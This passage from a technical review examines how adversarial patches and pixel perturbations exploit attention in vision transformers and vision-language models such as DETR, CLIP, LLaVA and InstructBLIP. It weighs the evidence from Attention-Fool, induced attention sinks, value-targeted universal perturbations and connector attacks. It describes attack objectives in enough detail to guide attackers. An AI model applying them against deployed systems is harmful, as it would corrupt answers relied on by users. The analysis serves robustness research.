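P is the table of all attention weights, X is the table of input tokens, and m is the largest softmax response across all queries. The first term covers the effect of the change through the values, and the second covers its effect through the attention weights. For each query, the softmax response is at most a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the largest and second-largest weights. This bound is about 0.005 when 197 tokens have equal weights and about 0.01 when one token has 99 per cent of the weight. It rises to 0.5 when two tokens have 50 per cent each, because a small change in their scores then moves a lot of weight from one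 to the other.

Concentrated attention protects against small changes in the scores but can leave the layer highly sensitive to changes in the values. If every query gives all its weight to the same token, m is zero and small changes in the scores have no effect. But ‖P‖ is then √n, its maximum, and any change in that token's value vector reaches every output.

Yudin and colleagues tested their softmax formula on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, using 1,000 photographs. On average, it overestimated the true response by 3.5 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the formula they took from Nair. This test is more relevant to images than the measurements on BERT, but it checks a formula for one step of attention, not the model's answers under attack.

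### Normalisation and residual connections

Layer normalisation, the most common kind, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This rules out the huge tokens in Kim and colleagues' proof. A simpler kind, RMSNorm, only divides the token by its length. According to Castin and colleagues, recent language models use RMSNorm, and most models now normalise just before attention instead of after it.

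However, normalisation can itself magnify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that the gain of layer normalisation grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. For example, a token with the numbers 5.01, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.99 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so layer normalisation turns it into 1, 1, −1 and −1. If a perturbation changes the token to 5.011, 5.009, 4.991 and 4.989, the output becomes about 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. A relative change of 0.02 per cent in the input has changed the output by 10 per cent, a gain of about 500. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, which caps the effect. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so it does not magnify a small relative change in this way.

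Residual connections add the output of attention to its input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the limit on magnification after this addition as 1 + L, where L is the limit for attention alone and the 1 comes from the original disturbance, which passes through unchanged. The addition may still shrink the disturbance relative to the size of the vector. If a token is 100 units long and attention adds a vector of length 10, an attack that alters the added vector by half its length changes the output of attention by 50 per cent but the sum by only about 5 per cent. A fair measurement therefore needs the gain both before and after the addition.

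### Differential attention

In differential attention, a recent design, each head computes two tables of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂ in place of the usual weights. The subtraction is intended to remove weight that both tables give to irrelevant tokens. When λ is 0.8, its default starting value, the combined weights for each query sum to 0.2 and some can be negative, so the output is no longer a weighted average of the values.

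Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, calculated the effect on the attention weights. Let g₁ and g₂ be the sizes of the two tables' gradients with respect to the perturbation, and θ the angle between those gradients. The size g of the combined gradient is then given by

g² = g₁² + λ²g₂² − 2λg₁g₂ cos θ

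Suppose λ is 0.8 and both gradients have size 1. If they point in opposite directions, cos θ is −1 and g² is 1 + 0.64 + 1.6 = 3.24, so g is 1.8. If they point in the same direction, g² is 1 + 0.64 − 1.6 = 0.04, so g is 0.2. The subtraction cancels most of a change that moves both tables the same way and magnifies one that moves them in opposite directions. The factor of 1.8 is relative to the first table alone, so whether the layer is more sensitive than ordinary attention also depends on how g₁ compares with the gradient of an ordinary layer.

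To test this, the researchers attacked CLIP and DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP with differential attention. Both had been trained on the same set of about 12 million captioned images, making the comparison better matched than most. On COCO photographs, DiffCLIP was more vulnerable at every perturbation budget and patch size. On ImageNet, it was slightly more vulnerable to small changes across the whole image, but the two models were almost equally vulnerable to patches. DiffCLIP's two gradients did often oppose each other, especially in the first layer.

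Experiments with the starting value of λ fit the formula less well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, attacks with a budget of 1/255 on a single-layer model succeeded 41 per cent of the time when λ started at 0.5 and 85 per cent at 0.8, but only 42 per cent at 0.95. The formula predicts a steady rise if the gradients are opposed and constant in size. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that excessive cancellation made the model less vulnerable above 0.8.

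On CIFAR-10, the differential model with one layer was more vulnerable than an ordinary vision transformer. As layers were added, attacks with perturbations of 1/255 succeeded less often against it, until it was the more robust of the two. At 4/255, attacks succeeded against both at high rates. The proposed explanation for the improvement with depth is that each layer cancels part of the disturbance left by the one before.

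The differential model did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. With four layers and a budget of 1/255, attacks succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time against the differential model and 23.1 per cent against the ordinary one. The differential model was more robust only at 4/255, where attacks succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for the ordinary model.

The theory offered for the reversal also has a gap. It limits the growth of a disturbance to an average factor per layer (b for ordinary attention, c for differential attention), so the limits for D layers are bᴰ and cᴰ. If c is smaller than b, the differential model has the lower limit at every depth, including one layer. The order of the limits can reverse only if the average factors change with depth, and the theory does not explain why they would.

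### Why a large bound does not prove fragility

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit, and the true worst case may be far below it. Luo and colleagues list an earlier attention bound from Hu and colleagues that grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 576 to 2,304 tokens multiplies that bound by about 16 and Castin and colleagues' bound by 2, though both describe the same layer.

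The slack compounds with depth because the usual bound for a whole network multiplies the limits of its layers. If attention has a limit of 1 at each of 24 residual connections, each connection has a limit of 2 and the product is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. If attention's limit is 0.1, the product is about 10. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks.

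Small bounds are more informative because they provide a guarantee. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct answer leads the next-best score by 2, and the lead cannot change by more than 4 times the length of the perturbation. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the answer. If the bound is 4,000 instead of 4, the guarantee covers only lengths below 0.0005, but a successful attack of that size may not exist. On a 224-pixel image, a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation of length about 12, so even a guarantee up to 0.5 would be far too weak for the attacks in most studies.

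Measuring a layer's local Lipschitz constant on real inputs, for instance from its largest singular value, gives a much tighter estimate than a bound that covers all inputs. But the change that produces the largest response may be impossible to create at that layer through small changes to the pixels, or it may not affect the final answer. In Takahashi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, deeper differential models had higher average local Lipschitz estimates per layer, but attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often against them.

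## Testing whether one input region can capture the attention weights

Researchers can try to make one small region of an image draw most of the attention weight and then check the model's answers, rather than calculating limits. Lovisotto and colleagues gave the first clear account of how this works. They tested image-only transformers, but most multimodal models use the same kind of transformer as their vision encoder.

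Their attacks used an adversarial patch, a square in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value, so the limit on the attack is the patch's area. Their 16-by-16-pixel patch covers about 0.5 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

### Why ordinary attacks miss the attention weights

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two routes through attention by dividing the gradient through the weights by the gradient through the values in several pre-trained models. In the first six layers of the vision transformers, the median ratio was mostly between 0.03 and 0.07, so the weights typically contributed about a twentieth as much as the values. An attack that follows this gradient therefore treats the weights as almost constant and works through the values. The imbalance often shrinks towards the end of the network. In the twelfth and last layer, the ratio reached 0.47 in one model but only 0.10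 in another.

In addition to the usual objective, the Attention-Fool attack uses a second one that rewards high pre-softmax scores between the model's queries and the key of the token under the patch. These scores still change where softmax is nearly flat, so they give the attack a usable gradient. One version of the second objective uses every query, and another uses only the query of the class token, which gathers the information used for classification.

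*Patch-Fool*, a similar attack, maximises the attention weights after softmax. When Lovisotto and colleagues ran its objective with their own search method, ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, kept 17.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.1 per cent under an attack with no attention objective. Targeting the scores before softmax is also difficult, because queries and keys vary in magnitude between heads and layers. When the researchers did not put the queries and keys on a common scale, ViT-B kept about 80 per cent accuracy.

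### Three conditions that make capture easy

Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention layer to find out when one token can receive nearly all the attention weight. They drew the numbers in each token at random, with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied each token by −w and the key matrix multiplied it by w. The attacker could change each number in the first token by at most ε, and succeeded if that token received at least 99 per cent of the attention weight for at least 95 per cent of the queries. The ε needed for success fell as w, d (the number of dimensions) and the size of μ increased.

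A short calculation shows why. Lowering every number in the first token by ε lowers every number in its key by wε. A query is −w times its own token, so its score with that key changes by w²ε times the sum of the token's numbers, divided by √d. The sum is about dμ, which gives

rise in score ≈ w²εμ√d

With w = μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the score rises by about 4 in 64 dimensions and about 14 in 768. In the earlier example with 197 evenly matched keys, a rise of 4 would give the key about a fifth of the attention weight, and a rise of 14 would give it nearly all of it.

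If μ is zero, the sum is positive for some tokens and negative for others, so the same change to a key raises its score with some queries and lowers it with the rest. If μ is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a key towards the queries' cluster raises its score with nearly all of them.

Trained vision transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long, and the normalisation before attention usually includes a learned shift, so the tokens are not centred on zero. To check the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices. Apart from scaling, this value is the ‖A‖ in the Lipschitz limits.

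| Layer | ViT-B or DeiT-B, untrained | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR encoder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 29.30 |

DeiT-B has the same design as ViT-B but a different training recipe, and DETR is an object detector. Training raised the value in ViT-B's first layer to about 76 times its starting level. A multimodal model that reuses a trained encoder also inherits these matrices, although the study did not measure CLIP.

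However, large singular values do not predict which model will fail. DeiT-B's are larger than ViT-B's in all six layers, yet it resisted the attacks better. When the capture objective targeted only the first layer, ViT-B's accuracy fell to zero, while DeiT-B kept 36.3 per cent despite its singular value of 175.28.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch in the top left corner and 250 attack steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Capture" is an objective, added to the usual loss, that targets the class token. Momentum carries part of each attack step's direction into the next. Models marked 384 take 384-pixel images, where the patch covers only 0.17 per cent of the area.

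| Model | No attack | Usual loss | With capture | Usual loss, momentum | With capture, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The study's headline result, a robust accuracy of zero, comes from the two smallest models, ViT-T and DeiT-T. This is weak evidence for capture, because the usual loss with momentum also reduced ViT-T's accuracy to zero and DeiT-T's to 1.5 per cent. ViT-B-384 provides stronger evidence. With momentum in both attacks, its accuracy was 13.2 per cent under the usual loss and 1.9 per cent under the capture objective.

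Momentum alone did about as much damage to the two ViT-B models as the capture objective alone, and much more to the DeiT models. A better search could therefore find some of what ordinary attacks had missed, even without the capture objective. The objective also helped less in other settings. With the patch in the centre of the image, it left DeiT-B-384 slightly more accurate than the usual loss with momentum did. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong class and used momentum, the objective changed the success rate by at most two points in any model.

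### Object detection with DETR

The evidence from DETR, an object detector, is stronger. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of tokens, and a transformer then finds and labels the objects. Detection is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections.

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near a corner of each of 100 photographs and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere, so they excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. The capture objective drew the queries in the encoder's first layer towards a single key out of at least 625. These are the mAP scores for their largest patch, 64 by 64 pixels, which covered less than 0.64 per cent of the image. R50 and R101 are DETR versions with a smaller and a larger convolutional network, and DC5 marks a finer token grid.

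| Version | No attack | Usual loss | Capture only | Both | Both, targeted token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

Only R101 fell below 3 mAP with this largest patch. With a 48-by-48-pixel patch, the capture objective alone left R50 at 42.19 mAP, no better for the attacker than the 42.08 with the usual loss.

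For the last column, the researchers replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image and left everything else as the patch had made it. This recovered most of the score lost to the capture attacks, so a single token was responsible for nearly all of their harm. The same replacement helped little after an attack with the usual loss (DC5-R50 stayed at about 17.5), so that damage did not depend on one token. The control does not separate the two routes through attention, because the replacement restored both the token's key and its value.

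Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first encoder layer because they suspected that the convolutional network's large output values made the transition to the transformer especially brittle. A connector also joins two networks, but they did not test any multimodal models.

### Later attacks and defences

*ViTGuard* (2024), a method for detecting adversarial images, included Attention-Fool among its test attacks. Like Attention-Fool, *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence against patches, attributes their effect to increased attention from other tokens to the patch.

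In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) confirmed that attention weights after softmax are a poor target for gradient attacks. Their attack used no patch, but changed every pixel by up to 8/255 to push the attention scores in the detector's encoder towards a corrupted pattern. In ten steps, it reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP on the 5,000 COCO validation images. The strongest earlier attack at the same budget, which targeted the detector's output, reduced it to about 4 mAP.

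They tried four patterns: spreading the attention evenly, reversing its order, shuffling it and moving its peak to the least relevant token. All four reduced DETR-R50 to below 3 mAP, and the researchers concluded that attention itself was the weakness. But changing every pixel alters the values as well as the scores. The four unrelated patterns would also do similar damage if any large disturbance of the encoder's tokens ruined detection.

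Their result on DINO-Swin-L, another detector, shows that an attack can corrupt attention without one region capturing it. Each query in this model reads only a few locations, so no single key can draw all the queries, but the attack still reduced the model's score from 56.8 to 1.44 mAP.

*DRIFT* (2026) measured whether a patch can draw attention from words in the fusion layers of π0, a robot-control model whose image and language tokens share self-attention layers. When the robot had to pick up a bowl, the area that the patch would later cover held 3.5 per cent of one camera's image tokens and received 1.7 per cent of the attention from the word "bowl" to that camera's tokens. With the patch in place, the area's share of that attention was 28 to 33 per cent over the first three steps of a failed run. This shows that a patch can capture attention across modalities, but the measurement comes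 from a single failed run and does not establish that the shift in attention caused the failure.

*TAPDreamer* (2026) tested whether attention causes the patch's effect in another robot-control model by leaving the patch in the image and restoring parts of the attention calculation to their clean state. Restoring the attention weights left about 34 per cent of the change in the model's internal representation and 32 per cent of the change in the robot's action. Restoring only the value vectors also removed most of the change. The same restorations had almost no effect on the changes caused by a random patch.

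Restoring either the attention weights or the values could remove most of the damage. One explanation is that the output also depends on the product of the two changes, which is negligible for small perturbations but not for a successful patch. Suppose a token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and its value from 1 to 10. Its contribution to the output then grows from 0.01 to 5. Restoring only the weight reduces the contribution to 0.1, and restoring only the value reduces it to 0.5. In such a case, it makes little sense to single out either one as the real weakness.

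A high concentration of attention also does not mean that a model is fragile. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and estimated how much each attention head in the first layer contributed to accuracy on perturbed images. The most helpful heads concentrated on blank white areas, while the heads that slightly reduced robustness spread their attention more widely and followed the content of the image. A model may therefore resist attacks well even if its attention maps look wrong to a person.

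### Attention sinks and their inheritance

In language models, some tokens draw large attention weights without any attack, even though they carry little relevant content. These tokens, called attention sinks, can include the marker at the beginning of a text and punctuation marks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the phenomenon and reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often draws the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when a query matches nothing in the text.

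Multimodal models have sinks among their image tokens too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B drew high attention whatever word the model was processing, even if the word was unrelated to them. The vectors of these tokens had extreme values at positions 1415 and 2533, more than 20 times the typical size of the vector's other numbers. The start-of-text marker had extreme values at the same two positions.

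Earlier research had found the same positions in LLaMA-2-7B, which was fine-tuned into Vicuna, the base for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Neither Vicuna's fine-tuning nor LLaVA's multimodal training changed them. Inheritance is the obvious explanation, since a model trained independently would be unlikely to have the same two positions out of thousands. Kang and colleagues found that image and text sinks also shared positions within other models: 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and VILA-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 3584 in InternVL2-8B.

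Blocking the flow of information from the image sinks to the text tokens barely changed LLaVA's performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably. The image sinks had high attention weights but contributed less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did. However, when the researchers moved 60 per cent of the weight on all sinks, including text sinks, to other image tokens in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers. The same change in selected heads improved its scores.

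Two later studies describe the mechanism in terms of keys. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared six ways of detecting image sinks in ten models from four families. The only one that worked measured how closely an image token's key aligns with the key of the language model's text sink. The extreme positions may therefore be a less reliable sign of a sink than Kang and colleagues assumed. Reducing the key alignment sent the attention back to the text sink and left the answers unchanged, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' blocking experiment.

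*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) found that shrinking the components of image and question tokens along the direction of the sink's key changed how attention was divided among those tokens. This happened because the components differ from token to token. Changing only the sink's score scales the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The sink in this study comes before the image in a fixed template, so its key is identical for every input.

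### False descriptions from induced sinks

An attacker can also try to create sinks. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) perturbed images so that a token in the model's own answer would become a sink for the words that followed. They then asked the model to describe each image in detail, and GPT-4 judged which sentences contained false content. Images with random noise served as a control. The table gives the percentage of sentences with false content. For both noise and attack, it shows the highest figure across perturbation budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255.

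| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.91 | 63.27 | 68.41 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.62 | 59.12 | 65.07 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.13 | 63.35 | 64.59 |
| Shikra | 52.95 | 56.07 | 57.88 |

The attack raised the rate, which was already above half, by about 5 to 6.5 points. Noise explains almost none of the increase for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, but more than half of it for MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. On a separate set of questions about images, the attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 60.00 to 52.33 per cent at 8/255.

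These effects are modest compared with the collapse of DETR, and attention may not account for all of them, because the attack had a second objective that made the chosen token's internal vector more like the average of the image and the prompt. The sinks are also words or punctuation marks in the generated answer, unlike those of Kang and colleagues, which are image tokens.

### Why inherited sinks do not prove inherited fragility

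There is good evidence that LLaVA inherited its sink pattern, but none that the pattern makes it more fragile than the language model it was built on. Kang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and Wang and colleagues did not attack the parent language models. Wang and colleagues also trace the problem to the examples used for multimodal training, in which answers tend to describe the image first and then drift into loosely related remarks. They found that models copied this habit and that sinks appeared where the drift began. If they are right, that weakness came largely from multimodal training rather than from the parent model.

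A link between inherited sinks and fragility is still plausible. The sink's key is the same for every input, so a perturbation that moved image tokens along that key's direction might shift attention in many images and cause a systematic error. However, *Beyond the Sink Token* changed the keys directly, and a small change in pixels might not move them the same way.

Researchers could compare Vicuna and LLaVA on the text tasks they share. They could change the internal vector of an ordinary word by the same relative amount in each model, increase the change until the word becomes an attention sink, and record the size of change at which the answers go wrong. If LLaVA is more fragile, it would fail at a smaller change. The test would also need a copy of Vicuna trained further on text alone as a control, to separate the effect of multimodal training from that of any further training.

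## Locating the weakness inside the encoder and the connector

In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, an image reaches the language model only through a vision encoder and a connector. Researchers can aim perturbations at these parts one at a time to look for where a small change in the pixels does the most harm.

### Attacking one part of attention at a time

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, compared the parts of attention inside the encoder. They divided its layers into early, middle and late groups. For each group, and for all layers together, they computed separate universal perturbations (single patterns added to every image) targeting the attention weights, queries, keys and values. They used 200,000 ImageNet photographs to compute patterns that turned the targeted vectors as far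 as possible from their original direction. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the 8/255 used in most studies.

They then ran the complete models on the perturbed images and measured the effect inside the language model and on its answer. Inside the language model, they took the last layer's vector for the final input token, which determines how the answer begins, and calculated its cosine similarity to the vector for the clean image. A similarity of 1 means the direction has not changed. They counted an attack as successful if the meaning of the answer, as judged by CLIP's text encoder, moved past a set threshold. The table gives both figures for the middle layers, using 1,000 photographs and a question about the main object in each.

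| Target | LLaVA-1.5: similarity, success | InstructBLIP: similarity, success | Qwen2.5-VL: similarity, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.757, 88.3% | 0.839, 67.5% | 0.900, 80.2% |
| Queries | 0.926, 35.8% | 0.730, 92.3% | 0.872, 92.1% |
| Keys | 0.825, 48.0% | 0.739, 91.5% | 0.878, 90.2% |
| Values | 0.410, 93.6% | 0.733, 93.7% | 0.856, 96.0% |

The perturbations aimed at values had the highest success rate in all three models. Kim and colleagues concluded that the weakness of these encoders is concentrated in the values of the middle layers.

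Attacking this target also did far more damage than attacking the encoder's final output, the usual target of earlier attacks. In a larger test, Kim and colleagues compared universal perturbations aimed at each target, again at 16/255. These are the scores on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

| Model | No attack | Encoder output | Middle-layer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 72.1 | 0.3 |
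| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 failed almost completely, often producing repetitive or meaningless phrases. An evaluation that attacked only the encoder's output would have rated the model as fairly robust. The advantage of the value target was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, at about 3 points.

Attacks on the encoder's output are still used because they take little computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a 2026 study, computed perturbations on the encoder alone and found that they remained effective against several models while needing much less memory and time than attacks computed through the whole model.

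### Are the values really the weak point?

Attacking the values works much better than attacking the other targets only in some comparisons. In InstructBLIP, the success rates for queries, keys and values are within 2.2 points of one another, and attacking the queries had a slightly larger effect on the language model's internal vector. In LLaVA-1.5, the success rate for values is far above those for queries and keys but only 5.3 points above that for attention weights. The gap between values and attention weights looks much wider when measured by the similarity of the internal vectors, which is 0.410 for values and 0.757 for attention weights. This similarity is also a poor guide to success across models, since Qwen2.5-VL had the highest success rate in the table with a similarity of 0.856.

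Kim and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most vulnerable region for all four targets, but in LLaVA-1.5, attacks on queries and keys succeeded more often in the early layers than in the middle ones (60.7 per cent against 35.8 for queries, and 81.4 against 48.0 for keys).

A more basic difficulty is that changing pixels to perturb a layer's values also perturbs its queries and keys, because the layer computes all three from the same token vectors. Every attack in the study searched the same perturbations, those within 16/255, and differed only in the quantity it tried to maximise. The results therefore rank objectives, and an objective may do badly because it rewards harmless changes.

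When Kim and colleagues attacked the values in every layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent when they attacked only the middle layers. The perturbation found by targeting the middle layers was also available to the all-layer attack, but the broader objective led the search to a less harmful one. The researchers attribute this to dilution, because part of the attack is directed at robust layers.

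Some harmless changes are easy to identify for keys. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector c to every key. The score of key j for a query q changes from q·kⱼ/√d to (q·kⱼ + q·c)/√d, so all the scores for that query rise or fall by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which means that the attention weights do not change at all. An objective that rewards movement of the keys would count this as a success. If the perturbation instead adds c to every value, the output becomes

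Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = o + c

because the weights sum to 1. The whole change passes through, whatever the weights are.

Kim and colleagues' plots of the value vectors suggest that their attack made the vectors of different tokens more alike. The plots have tokens on the vertical axis and positions within the vector on the horizontal axis. In a late layer of CLIP, the perturbation produced the same vertical stripes for different images, which means that many tokens had similar numbers at the same position. If the values of all tokens become nearly identical, the layer's output is nearly the same however attention is distributed, and the layer loses the information that distinguishes one part of the image from another.

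The gradient-based search may also favour values. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradients mostly bypass the attention weights in the early layers of image classifiers. An attack on a middle layer sends its gradient back through those early layers, so it probably works mainly through their values, whatever its target. If the target is the attention weights, the gradient also has to pass through the target layer's own softmax, which may be almost flat. Attacks on weights could therefore succeed less often because the search is weaker, not because the weights are more robust. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from another study's models. It also doesn't explain why attacks on queries and keys, which come before softmax, did worse than attacks on the weights in LLaVA-1.5.

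The choice of distance measure mattered more than some of the differences between targets. Replacing cosine distance with mean squared error reduced the success rate of the value attack on InstructBLIP from 93.7 to 85.4 per cent, below the rates for queries and keys under cosine distance. For LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the same change reduced it from 98.2 to 33.8 per cent. A fair ranking of the targets would need the best available objective for each.

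Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, made a separate case for targeting values. They wanted to make a model misreport one object, such as calling a dog a cat, without changing what it reports about the rest of the picture. They found that in CLIP's final output, a few positions that describe the whole image dominate each patch's vector. Values in the last layer did not show this pattern and corresponded more closely to the object in each place. The highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for values and 0.22 for the final output, and for "horse" it was 0.33 and 0.25. Their attack improved on the success rate of earlier methods by 36 per cent on average.

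This supports values as a target for precise changes, but it only weakly supports Kim and colleagues' ranking. Nie and colleagues compared values with the encoder's output, not with queries or keys, and their attack also refined the values and selected them by how well they matched a text. They used the last layer, whereas Kim and colleagues' attack on values in the late layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder succeeded only 36.2 per cent of the time. The two attacks had different goals, so both results can be right. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) added a value objective to another attack, but it took the idea from an earlier method and presented the expected advantage as a hypothesis.

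Researchers could better test where the damage travels by restoring the clean values or the clean attention weights in the middle layers while keeping the perturbed image as input, as *TAPDreamer* did for a robot-control model. Even a clear result would not settle where to strengthen the encoder, because there is evidence that adversarially trained encoders gain their robustness mainly in shallow layers.

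### Did the models inherit this weakness?

LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a frozen copy of CLIP's, so it certainly inherited any flaw that the perturbation exploits there. This does not show that LLaVA-1.5 is more fragile than CLIP, because Kim and colleagues did not test CLIP on its own on the same classification task. They found that attention in the language models became blurred and misplaced, even among text tokens. But the language models were working from badly distorted image tokens by then, and even a sound layer would be expected to show unusual attention with such input.

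Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained its encoder from scratch instead of taking it from CLIP, and the middle-layer values were again the most effective target, so the pattern does not depend on reusing CLIP. It may come from something these encoders share, such as the transformer design, or from the method of attack.

### Attacking through the connector

The connector is the next place where a disturbance could grow. In a 2025 study of connectors, Zhang and colleagues attacked the encoder's output and then the connector's, each time maximising the mean squared change in that output. They took any extra harm from the connector attack as a sign that the connector had added a weakness to the encoder's.

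The experiments used 2,000 image-question pairs from VQA v2. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and computed a new perturbation for every image. Results varied little across five runs of each experiment. LLaVA-1.5 uses a perceptron as its connector, and InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former. The InstructBLIP models use either Vicuna or Google's FlanT5 as their language model. The last column shows how many more points the attack through the connector took off the score.

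| Model | No attack | Encoder attack | Connector attack | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-7B | 77.31 | 69.30 | 71.21 | −1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna-13B | 78.56 | 70.55 | 72.91 | −2.36 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 75.53 | 44.94 | 41.48 | 3.46 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 68.22 | 42.02 | 36.96 | 5.06 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 72.43 | 43.51 | 34.15 | 9.36 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 71.86 | 43.57 | 31.01 | 12.56 |

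Passing the attack through the Q-Former made it stronger in all four InstructBLIP models, while passing it through the perceptron made it slightly weaker in both LLaVA models. Zhang and colleagues call the Q-Former a compressed projector because it reduces any image to a small, fixed number of vectors. They concluded that Q-Formers add a weakness of their own and that perceptrons do not.

However, the encoder attack caused most of the loss. It lowered the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B by 30.6 points, and the connector attack lowered it by another 3.5. The extra loss from the connector attack ranged from 3.5 to 12.6 points among models with the same Q-Former design and nearly identical encoders. It was larger in both FlanT5 models than in either Vicuna model, so it depends on the language model, on how each Q-Former was trained to work with it, or on both.

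### Borrowed and newly trained connectors

An attacker may know a model's encoder and the design of its connector but not the connector's weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by computing the attack through a substitute (surrogate) connector, either taken from a related model or newly trained with a different language model. The table gives the scores of the four InstructBLIP models under attacks through different Q-Formers, again at 8/255.

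| Q-Former used for the attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | FlanT5-XL | FlanT5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (encoder attack) | 44.94 | 42.02 | 43.51 | 43.57 |
| From the Vicuna-7B model | 41.48 | 40.20 | 38.56 | 38.04 |
| From the Vicuna-13B model | 39.76 | 36.96 | 38.89 | 39.16 |
| One newly trained | 41.79 | 39.31 | 40.06 | 40.32 |
| Three newly trained | 39.80 | 37.32 | 37.58 | 38.07 |

Every surrogate made the attack stronger than the encoder attack, so the weakness does not depend on the exact weights of one Q-Former. But attacks on four LLaVA-1.6 models through borrowed or newly trained perceptrons were always weaker than the encoder attack, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

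The Vicuna-7B column gives a reason to treat all of these figures with caution. Attacking that model through its own Q-Former left its score at 41.48, but using the Vicuna-13B model's Q-Former reduced it to 39.76. Knowing the correct weights should help an attacker, so the attack with full knowledge had not found the worst perturbation available. More steps or another objective might change the size of the gap between encoder and connector attacks.

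The attack's strength also depended on how the surrogate was trained. BLIP-2's first training stage teaches a Q-Former three tasks: giving matching images and texts similar vectors, deciding whether an image and a text belong together, and writing captions. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates on each task separately and averaged the four victims' scores under attack. Attacks using surrogates trained only on captioning reduced the average to 40.70, almost as low as the 40.37 for all three tasks. Surrogates trained only to give matching pairs similar vectors reduced it to 43.78, about the same as the encoder attack's 43.51. The attack was clearly weaker with surrogates trained only to decide whether pairs belonged together, which reduced the average to 48.17.

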